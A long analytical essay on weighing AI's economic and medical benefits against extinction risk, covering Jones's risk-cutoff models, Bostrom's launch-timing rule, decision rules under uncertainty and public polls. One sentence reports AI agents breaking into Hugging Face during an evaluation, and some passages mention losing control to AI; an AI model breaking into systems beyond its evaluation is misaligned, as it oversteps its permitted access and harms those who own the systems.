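The dispute is mainly about how long each doubling of AI's research ability takes compared with the one before. Call this ratio k, and suppose the first doubling takes a year. If k is 0.7, ten doublings, which multiply the ability about a thousandfold, take just over three years. If k is 1.2, they take 26 years. Thorstad's evidence suggests that k rises as ideas get harder to find. His opponents reply that k can stay below 1 because each doubling also adds many AI agents that do research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies warned of a real risk that automated AI research will accelerate capability beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

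The researchers in the 2023 survey were split on the intelligence explosion argument. Their median answer was a 41–60% chance that it is broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level. The median for within 30 years was 60%.

Even if Thorstad is right, people could lose control slowly. An AI system doesn't have to improve a thousandfold to be better than every human programmer, and a company could run a million copies of it. Slower progress gives people more time to notice and fix failures, so his argument is a good reason to lower the estimate for step 3. It is a weaker reason to lower the estimate for step 1, since 26 years is still well within this century.

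### Three ways to choose without an agreed probability

Informed people's estimates of the chance of losing control differ by a factor of ten or more, but a ministry still has to decide whether to invest. Economists compare such estimates with risk cutoffs when they ask whether the world should build superintelligence, but a single programme changes the risk much less.

Suppose a government can fund general models, fund only narrow systems, or fund nothing. If control of AI is robust, general models bring a net benefit of $30 billion and narrow systems bring $18 billion. If control is fragile, funding general models raises the chance that everyone in the United States dies by 1 in 10,000, and funding narrow systems raises it by 1 in 100,000. At the usual value of a statistical life, these risks add expected losses of $340 billion and $34 billion. The benefits and risks are invented for illustration.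 The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| Programme | Control robust | Control fragile | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models | +30 | −310 | −310 | 310 |
| Narrow systems | +18 | −16 | −16 | 16 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

*Expected value* needs a probability. If q is the chance that control is fragile, general models are worth 30 − 340q and narrow systems 18 − 34q. General models come out ahead when q is below about 3.9%, and narrow systems do between there and 53%. A government that used the superforecasters' 0.38% would fund general models, while one that used the researchers' median of 5% would choose narrow systems. (This is a rough use of the estimates, because someone might think control fragile and still expect people to avoid a catastrophe.)

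Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't remove the difficulty, because different averages favour different choices. The ordinary average of 0.38% and the researchers' mean of 16.2% is 8.3%, which favours narrow systems. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for combining very different estimates, is 2.5%, which favours general models. The ordinary average makes more sense here if one group is roughly right and the government can't tell which.

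*Precaution*, in its strictest form, means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, which here means funding nothing. The rule ignores probability, so following it would mean rejecting the narrow programme even if the chance that control is fragile were one in a billion. This choice also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If narrow systems might stop a deadly pandemic, refusing to fund them has a terrible worst case too, and the rule no longer gives an obvious answer. Under a milder version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. That version would allow the narrow programme with safeguards.

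Under *minimax regret*, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice the government could have made had it known the truth. Funding nothing forgoes $30 billion if control is robust, and funding general models is $310 billion worse than funding nothing if control is fragile. The rule favors narrow systems, whose maximum regret is $16 billion.

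This is an attractive compromise, but adding an option to the list can change how the others rank. A government might also consider a safety research programme that loses $2 billion if control is robust and brings $100 billion if it is fragile. Including it raises the largest regret to $116 billion for narrow systems and $100 billion for funding nothing, so funding nothing now ranks above narrow systems, although neither option has changed. The safety programme ranks first, with a largest regret of $32 billion. A government that uses this rule should therefore take care not to leave out serious options.

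Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk are too poorly founded to guide policy. They recommend making society more resilient and paying for research that would reduce the uncertainty. In this example, narrow systems are a reasonable choice for someone who shares their doubts, because they are the best option across a wide range of probabilities and never lose much. Different payoffs could change that, particularly if the narrow programme brought much smaller benefits.

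### When tiny probabilities decide everything

A well-known weakness of expected value is that a large enough loss can outweigh any benefit, however improbable the loss. The deaths of everyone in the United States come to about $3,400 trillion at the usual value of a statistical life. If counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times larger, the expected harm of a programme with a $30 billion benefit exceeds that benefit once the programme raises the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 110 million. Nobody could show that any computing grant raises the risk by less than that, so an opponent could use this argument to block every grant. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes an extreme version of the problem, in which a thief talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

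The objection is fairly weak when applied to the overall risk, because the probabilities aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260. Jones points out that the United States gave up roughly 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The danger from Covid-19 was immediate, whereas the superforecasters' figure covers the period to 2100, but governments do act on risks of this size.

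The objection is stronger against claims about a single programme, where the change in risk may be one in a million or less and nobody can measure it. A supporter could also invent a one-in-a-million chance that funding the programme prevents a catastrophe, for instance by leading to a vaccine or a better safety method. Without evidence for either claim, there is no reason to let one of them decide whether to fund the programme.

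Judging similar grants together and asking for a plausible route from the research to the danger is more sensible than ignoring all probabilities below a certain threshold, as some philosophers would. A government that ignored anything under 1 in 100,000 could divide the general programme in the table into 20 grants, each adding 1 in 200,000 to the risk, and approve every one, even though together they would add 1 in 10,000.

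## Weighing faster growth and longer lives against extinction

A government that has estimated the probability of catastrophe still needs to know how much risk the benefits would justify. Charles Jones calculates this for the whole world in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Jones asks whether to use a powerful AI system at all, a much larger decision than whether to fund a grant. But judging a grant requires several of the same assumptions, and a few of them change the answer completely.

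### How much a richer life is worth

An extra $1,000 a year matters more to someone living on $10,000 than to someone living on $1 million. Economists use a number called gamma (γ) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. People with a high γ dislike gambling with their living standards because they have less to gain from consuming more than they have to lose from consuming less.

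If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so wellbeing can rise without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so all future doublings together add only twice as much as the next one, and wellbeing has a ceiling.

Jones also needs to put a value on a year of life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, the usual $10 million value of a statistical life comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of average consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because each year of life becomes more enjoyable while an extra dollar buys less enjoyment.

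### When to switch the system off

In Jones's simpler model, people choose how long to run the AI system. Consumption grows at rate g while it runs, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. After they switch it off, the survivors keep the consumption they have reached but get no further growth. They should stop when

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = g ÷ δ.

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. Running the system for one more year raises an average American's annual consumption from $40,000 to $44,000 from then on. It also brings a 1% chance of losing every future year of life. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, or $240,000, the expected loss is $2,400 a year. The $4,000 gain is larger, so people should keep the system on. The loss equals the gain once people are rich enough to value a year of life at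 ten times their annual consumption.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the best plan carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. In return, it offers a much larger gain than the growth in American output per person since 1870, which was only about 18-fold. With a γ of 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, because the ceiling on wellbeing makes further growth much less valuable.

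If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is $4,800 from the start, more than the $4,000 gain, so people should never switch the system on, whatever γ is. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Under log utility, doubling the risk changes the best choice from 40 years of use to none. This is a serious limitation because expert estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

Faster growth has less effect than one might expect. If the system produced 30% annual growth with a 1% annual risk of extinction, the best plan under log utility would be to run it for 80 years, with a 55% chance of extinction over that period. With a γ of 2, people should still stop after about five years.

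A government can use the same rule for a small programme. Suppose public research would permanently raise everyone's consumption by 0.01%. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the programme is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of extinction by less than a sixth of 0.01%, or about 1 in 60,000.

### The highest risk worth taking

Jones's second model is more realistic. Without the AI system, consumption still grows by 2% a year, and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Using the system raises growth to 10% permanently but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, p. If U₀ is the total value of the future without the system and U₁ is its value with the system when everyone survives, people should go ahead when (1 − p) × U₁ is greater than U₀. The risk cutoff is therefore

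1 − U₀/U₁.

Jones also considers two systems that are more impressive. One halves mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average, and the other immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
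| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only a couple of percentage points, while longer lives raise it by about 24. Infinite consumption adds little because wellbeing has a ceiling. With a γ of 2, an average American's wellbeing on Jones's scale is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Future years count for 2% less each year, half of it because some people will have died, so a future spent entirely at the ceiling is worth 7/0.02 = 350. With 2% growth, wellbeing approaches the ceiling slowly and the future is worth 325. With 10% growth, wellbeing rises faster and the future is worth about 342, so infinite consumption would add only about 8 more.

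Halving mortality changes the calculation much more. Future years then count for only 1.5% less each year, so a future at the ceiling is worth 7/0.015, or about 467. Subtracting a little for the time it takes to get there leaves 458, compared with 325 without the system. The gain is larger because a second century of life can be almost as good as the first, while a second fortune adds little to a person's enjoyment of the same year. Dying of cancer and dying in a global catastrophe are also similar losses from one person's point of view. In the simpler model, cutting annual mortality by half a percentage point exactly offsets an annual extinction risk of half a percentage point.

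The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is almost exactly the cutoff for a γ of 2 without longer lives, and the mean estimate of 16.2% is far above it. Both are well below 29%. But those estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, so the same researchers would presumably give a higher risk if they assumed somebody did.

### Which value of gamma to use

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post that tests variations on the model, reports that studies of people's economic choices suggest a γ of around 1.5. With that value and no gain in life expectancy, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10%.

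*The Economics of p(doom)* also uses 1.5 and finds a cutoff of only 0.28%, even though it assumes that AI brings growth of 30% a year. Most of the difference comes from the value it places on life. Its results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an average American. People don't value their lives that highly when they choose jobs or buy safer cars, so Jones's figure of six is the better guide to their preferences about their own lives. A very low cutoff needs another justification, such as a belief that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves.

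Even a good estimate of γ comes from choices about ordinary sums of money. Nobody has observed how people choose when the prize is 55 times their present consumption, and a person's attitude to saving may be a poor guide to their attitude to human extinction.

In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), an extension of Jones's paper, Tom Houlden suggests that the ceiling on wellbeing may also move. A king in 1500 could not buy antibiotics at any price, and AI might likewise invent things that no amount of money can buy today. If such inventions immediately raised everyone's wellbeing by one point and the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for a γ of 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 17%.

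### Whether longer lives need the dangerous system

The cutoffs of 26.5% and 29% hold only if mortality would stay at 1% a year forever without the AI system. If medicine would halve mortality anyway, the halving isn't a benefit of the system, and Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 4.3% for a γ of 2 and 1.6% for a γ of 3. These are slightly below the figures without any medical progress.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If safer research would bring the same improvement 20 years later, the cutoff would be about 12% for a γ of 2 and 10% for a γ of 3. Getting the treatments early would justify a substantial risk, but less than half as much as getting treatments that would otherwise never arrive.

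A government that funds narrow medical systems, or medical research without AI, gets some of the benefits of superintelligence without the danger. The more of those benefits it can get this way, the less risk is worth taking for the rest. But the evidence for narrow systems so far is about finding tumours and predicting protein structures, which is a long way from halving mortality. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would halve it either, and new drugs would still need human trials, which take time because bodies respond slowly.

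### Growth and safety without running the system

Houlden also assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year after the AI system is switched off. Jones's simpler model has no growth without AI, which makes switching it off look worse than it would be. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% annual risk, Houlden's change cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15 and the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. The change matters much less when γ is higher, because people would use the system for only a few years anyway.

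Houlden then asks whether people should pause for six months before using a system that brings 30% growth, if the pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, but it helps only when γ is low and either people discount the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the gain in safety, and the pause lowers the value of the future by around 0.4%.

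When Houlden let people choose the length of the pause, some of the best pauses lasted for years. If the annual risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, it drops from 1% to 0.6% after five years and to 0.27% after 13. In 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some worthwhile pauses, so the original results were too unfavourable to waiting. Those results also assume that waiting alone makes AI safer, but Houlden points out that this would require safety research during the pause. Jones examined how much to spend on such research in a later paper.

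### Whether extinction is worse than separate deaths

Jones treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each person faces the same 10% risk in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two are different, and that this would justify lower cutoffs.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction takes away their descendants too. A parent who would accept a 5% risk of dying in an operation may therefore refuse a 5% risk of dying along with their children.

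The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Counting only people alive now, most of the loss comes with the first 99%. Parfit thought that killing the last 1% would be far worse once all later generations counted equally, as Alexandrie and Eden explain in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*

In a summary of their work, Alexandrie says that this argument depends on an assumption about how the world's population would grow after a catastrophe. If the 80 million survivors of a 99% catastrophe grew by 2% a year, they would number eight billion again after about 230 years. For a species that would otherwise last 100,000 years, this is a brief interruption, whereas extinction would lose all the remaining years. But if the population grows at the same rate as it would have without the catastrophe,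 as in Jones's model, every later generation is also 99% smaller, and the two catastrophes are almost equally bad. Recovery seems more plausible, since people would have plenty of empty land and many of the old books and tools, so Parfit's view is probably nearer the truth for anyone who counts future generations.

A government that agrees can give extinction extra weight. If it counts extinction as about twice as bad as the lost lives in Jones's model, the cutoff for a γ of 2 falls from 4.9% to about 2.5%. With longer lives, the cutoff falls from 29% to 17%.

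### Counting people who don't exist yet

Jones's baseline fits more than one view about future people, because the formula uses only the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate. He sets this difference at 1%. That could represent a person-affecting view like Bostrom's, with a discount rate of 1% and no births counted, or an impersonal view, with a discount rate of 3% and births of 2% a year.

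Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers the difference from 1% to −0.45% in the case of infinite consumption. With a γ of 2 and unchanged mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%.

This happens because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and the formula counts the wellbeing of everyone added. Jones uses a simpler example to show that the result doesn't depend on endless growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time. Someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing, without discounting, would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double lifespans.

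A recommendation to accept a 91% chance of extinction is a better reason to doubt this way of counting than to take the gamble. harsimony tries some alternatives, with results that are just as sensitive:

| How the model treats population | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Jones's original version | 30% |
| AI also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year | 52% |
| The same, but wellbeing rises with the logarithm of population | 36% |
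| The same, with extra people adding still less | 8% |

These cutoffs also apply to a single decision. People who accepted a 52% risk three times would have an 11% chance of surviving all three, so a series of increasingly powerful systems would need a stricter rule. A government could reasonably use Jones's model to compare growth with danger without letting the number of possible future people decide the question.

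### Whose tolerance for risk should count

People would disagree about using the system even if they agreed on the probabilities. With growth of 10% and a γ of 2, starting the system is worthwhile for someone with average American consumption if the annual risk is below 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone with half that consumption and 0.8% for someone with twice as much. The poorer person gains more from each extra dollar and, in the model's terms, has a less comfortable life to lose.

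*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a fellow, concludes that poorer countries may tolerate more risk than rich ones. That would make sense if the growth reached them. In the model, everyone's consumption rises at the same rate, but in reality most of the early profits could go to the owners of a few American and Chinese companies.

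The model also breaks down at low incomes. With a γ of 2, it implies that life isn't worth living on less than about $5,700 a year, yet many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. Jones fitted the model to average Americans, so it is poor evidence of what people in Kenya or Bangladesh would choose.

The people running AI companies are rich, so with an ordinary γ they should be especially cautious, but Jones thinks entrepreneurs may be unusually tolerant of risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* predicts that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision for everyone, under pressure from their rivals. A founder's fortune also depends on the company's success, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe own no part of the company.

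People can decide for themselves whether to take most risks, as when a patient refuses an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, but nobody can opt out of extinction. This is a reason to give cautious people's preferences more weight than a simple average would. Giving the most cautious person a veto would go too far, however, because people with fatal illnesses also have a stake in faster medical research. Future people can't be asked, and the decision will partly determine which of them exist.

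In February 2026, 63% of American adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

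CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it and are optimistic about scientific advances. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), almost half of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

Two other surveys asked specifically about superhuman systems. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 adults surveyed opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. Both organisations campaign for stronger rules, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But Quinnipiac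 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found broad support for safety requirements, with 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slow development, and 9% against.

Taken literally, "proven safe" means a risk cutoff close to zero, well below most of Jones's. The respondents probably didn't all mean this, because the questions didn't include a longer life in return for the risk. Pollsters could test the model better by asking people what chance of extinction they would accept for another century of life. They should also ask what chance people would accept if safer research could bring the same treatments 20 years later.

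Most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, and only 3% had a lot.

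## When waiting is worth what it costs

To set the cutoffs, Jones compares using a dangerous AI system with doing without it. People could also use it later, after researchers have made it safer. But about 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of those who die during the delay. Bostrom tries to work out how long a delay is justified despite those deaths.

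Whether waiting is worthwhile matters for research budgets because public money may change when superintelligence arrives. Hastening it is a drawback of funding capability research if more time would make people safer, but a benefit if the extra time would achieve little.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He prefers this to some critics' comparison with Russian roulette. People will still die of something else if they refuse superintelligence, whereas a roulette player can stay safe by not playing. A patient can also delay surgery in the hope of a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

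Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

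(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The risk cutoff is about 97%. At a risk of 96%, for example, people live another 56 years on average, although in 24 cases out of 25 everyone dies immediately.

The cutoff depends heavily on what the new medicine can do. If it raises people's remaining years from 40 to only 60, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, the cutoff is 67%. The 97% figure assumes that a superintelligence could stop ageing, and nobody knows whether it could.

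### A rule for when to stop waiting

Suppose now that people can choose the date. Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone, k the yearly rate at which safety work reduces P, and m the yearly rate at which people die while they wait. If life after a successful launch is very long, what matters most is a person's chance of reaching it. Another year of waiting changes that chance in two ways:

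- Safety work raises it by k × P.
- Ordinary deaths lower it by m × (1 − P), because dying first costs a person only a launch that would have succeeded.

People should keep waiting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when kP = m(1 − P), so the time to launch is when

P = m ÷ (m + k).

This example assumes a starting risk of 20% and a death rate of 2.5% a year. If the risk falls at a continuous rate, k, of 25% a year, people should launch when it reaches 0.025/0.275, or about 9%. That takes ln(0.20/0.091)/0.25 years, or a little over three. If k is only 5%, they should launch at any risk below 33%, so they should launch now.

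Bostrom's full formula also includes the years people live before the launch and the deaths that continue after it. These terms lengthen the three-year wait only slightly, to 3.3 years.

As Bostrom notes, Binder (2021) worked out the underlying condition, but compared the launch risk with the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Someone who holds an impersonal view might use that chance for m, since one person's death doesn't end the human future. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a k of 25%, people should wait until the launch risk has fallen to 0.4%, which takes about 16 years.

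| Launch date | Chance that a person alive now gets past the launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 80% |
| In 3 years | 84% | 90% |
| In 16 years | 67% | 98% |

Waiting three years is better than not waiting, both for people alive today and for humanity as a whole. Waiting another 13 years lowers each living person's chances by 17 percentage points but raises humanity's by eight, so whether to wait the extra 13 years depends on whose lives count.

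The length of the wait doesn't simply rise or fall with the speed of safety progress. The next table again uses a death rate of 2.5%. (k is a continuous rate, so at 100% the risk falls by about 63% over a year.)

| k | Launch when the risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None | 11 years |
| 5% | 33% | None | 18 years |
| 25% | 9% | 3 years | 9 years |
| 100% | 2.4% | 2 years | 3.5 years |

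A long wait is most justified when the danger from superintelligence starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If the danger falls quickly, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it falls very slowly, waiting reduces it too little to be worthwhile.

On these figures, with a 20% risk and a k of 25%, a month's delay raises each living person's chance of surviving past the launch by 0.25 percentage points, equivalent to saving 20 million lives in a world of eight billion. With a k of 5%, the same delay loses the equivalent of nearly 7 million lives. A government that speeds up capability research could therefore do great harm or great good through timing alone, depending on k, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing into safety research could halve the danger in 2.9 months, which would make k nearly 290%. That figure is also a guess, because Gan fitted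 it to forecasters' judgments.

### Where the rule is too simple

The rule assumes that people could launch a superintelligence today, that they know the risk and that no rival will launch first. It also assumes that everyone alive would get the longer life, and that the only bad result is everyone's death. It therefore leaves out futures in which people survive under machines they can't remove.

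The 2.5% death rate is also too high for short waits. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with 40 years left face the same risk of dying every year, but most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. With that rate and a starting risk of 20%, people should wait nearly eight years if k is 25%. If k is 5%, they should wait eight or nine years, whereas the original figures favoured launching at once. The true waits would be somewhat shorter because people alive today will die faster as they age, but the correction still removes much of the case for hurrying.

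Better medicine also reduces the harm of waiting. If other research halved the death rate from 2.5% to 1.25%, the wait with a k of 25% would grow from about three years to nearly six. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer delay. A government that funds medical research, including narrow AI systems for medicine, therefore also allows more time for safety research.

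Bostrom tests several other changes. Discounting later years at 3% lengthens the wait from 3.3 years to 3.7. Caution lengthens it too, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because once that life is good enough, people care mainly about their chance of reaching it.

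The best date also differs from person to person. Someone with ten years left has a yearly death rate of about 10% and, with a k of 25%, should accept any risk below 29%. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 6%, which takes between four and five years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many old and sick people, would make the best date earlier.

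Bostrom's more detailed model lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it is built, they can probe it directly and use it to help with the work, so he expects some weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown. If k is 200% at first, people should keep waiting until the risk is about 1.2%. When k drops to 5%, they should launch at any risk below 33%, so the pause ends when safety work slows down, even if the system is still quite dangerous.

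This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works only if researchers can study the finished system safely. But a system can do damage before anyone launches it, as OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Bostrom also concedes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, which leaves little time for a pause at the end.

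Testing could improve the decision. In one version of the model, a system whose true risk is r fails each test with probability r. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests less than 1% of the time, compared with about half the time for a 20% risk and about three-quarters of the time for a 10% risk. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also help only if the people in charge would delay after a failure.

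A badly run pause could do more harm than the models predict. Bostrom warns that research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips could keep improving during a pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden. A temporary ban might also become permanent if each new group of officials leaves the launch to its successors.

### Objections to counting only people alive now

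In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom leaving out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work made the welfare of people in the far future central to the study of existential risk, but in his timing paper he sets them aside and promises to consider them later. Häggström thinks that "later" may never come if someone acts on the first half of the analysis.

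Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how well people's lives go and largely ignores what they want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of everyone's death they would accept for a thousand-year life. Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

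Bostrom says in the paper that its models don't support any particular policy by themselves. In an online discussion, he added that he treats the person-affecting view as one bloc in a "moral parliament", where each view has some influence over the final decision, rather than as the whole truth. Häggström had expected a defence of this kind and calls it a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The defence fairly describes what the calculations prove, but the paper's abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and a minister could easily read that as advice.

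Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says P can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One commenter pointed out that the first calculation would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than 40. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous, but the commenter thinks it is better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

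Bostrom answered that the calculation was meant to show only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and some people object to unequal results even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to think the massacre is worse than the calculation suggests, but they don't make the gamble better. Average life expectancy can't justify either one without an account of when it is right to impose a risk of death on people who refuse it.

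Even a small concern for future generations justifies a much longer wait. The same commenter considered people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a 20% starting risk, a k of 25% and a death rate of 2.5%, they could wait between ten and eleven years instead of three, and the risk of extinction would fall from 9% to about 1.4%. Many parents and grandparents would probably accept that trade, so the three-year answer applies to people who care almost exclusively about those already alive.

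### Danger that builds up during the wait

In Binder's version of the rule, the launch is a step risk, taken once, and the background extinction risk is a state risk, which accumulates during the wait. A higher background risk justifies an earlier launch if a successful superintelligence would remove that risk. With a k of 25%, raising the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year shortens the wait from 16 years to about seven.

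*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technology as a whole. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and people must pass through a dangerous level to reach a safer one. If the dangerous level carries a 0.5% yearly risk, spending 20 years there gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Moving twice as fast cuts the time to 10 years and the chance to 4.9%. Faster progress may make the risk rise sooner, which could alarm people at the time, but the total risk is lower.

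If no safer level of technology exists, the yearly risk never falls towards zero, and a catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology advances. Stopping at a dangerous level also leads to catastrophe eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

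They also suggest that the danger will eventually fall, because people will pay more for safety as they get richer. In one example with good policy, humanity starts with a 65% chance of long-term survival and a current risk of 0.1% a year. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

Step risk complicates this result. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power z. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger by 2^z but halves the time needed for the same progress, so the total danger is multiplied by 2^(z − 1). Speed makes no difference to the total if z is 1, as in Jones's models, but doubling the speed doubles the total danger if z is 2. For AI, z could well be above 1, because developers who release models faster have less time to examine each one and fix the problems they find.

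The result for state risk also assumes that everything affecting safety speeds up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexamples, the danger grows with technology while protective tools improve only with time. Humanity then has about a 14% chance of surviving forever if technology advances with the square root of time, and no chance if it advances faster than in direct proportion to time. AI raises a similar worry, because safety researchers and regulators may not be able to work twice as fast when models improve twice as fast.

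In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping technology in general, but a weaker one for a programme that speeds up only AI capability. They point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research. A government can choose between AI projects in the same way.

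### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Waiting can also give people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a society that learns about a technology's harms over time, and finds that such a society should adopt it gradually. If adoption is hard to reverse, waiting keeps open the option of refusing. The abstract of the published version adds that when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

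Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only when people use a technology. For instance, laboratory tests may not show how a tutoring program affects students' motivation over several years. In such cases people learn nothing by waiting, and they discover the harm sooner if they start using the technology sooner.

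A two-year example in the style of Gans's model shows how much depends on the kind of learning. An AI system brings $10 billion a year in benefits, but has a 35% chance of also doing $30 billion of damage a year. The more widely people use it in the first year, the more likely they are to discover any damage, and full use is certain to reveal it.

| Choice in the first year | Expected net benefit over two years |
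|---|---|
| Full use, which people can reverse | $6 billion |
| Full use, which they can't reverse | −$1 billion |
| Half use, which they can't reverse | $1 billion |
| No use, while a laboratory test settles the question | $6.5 billion |

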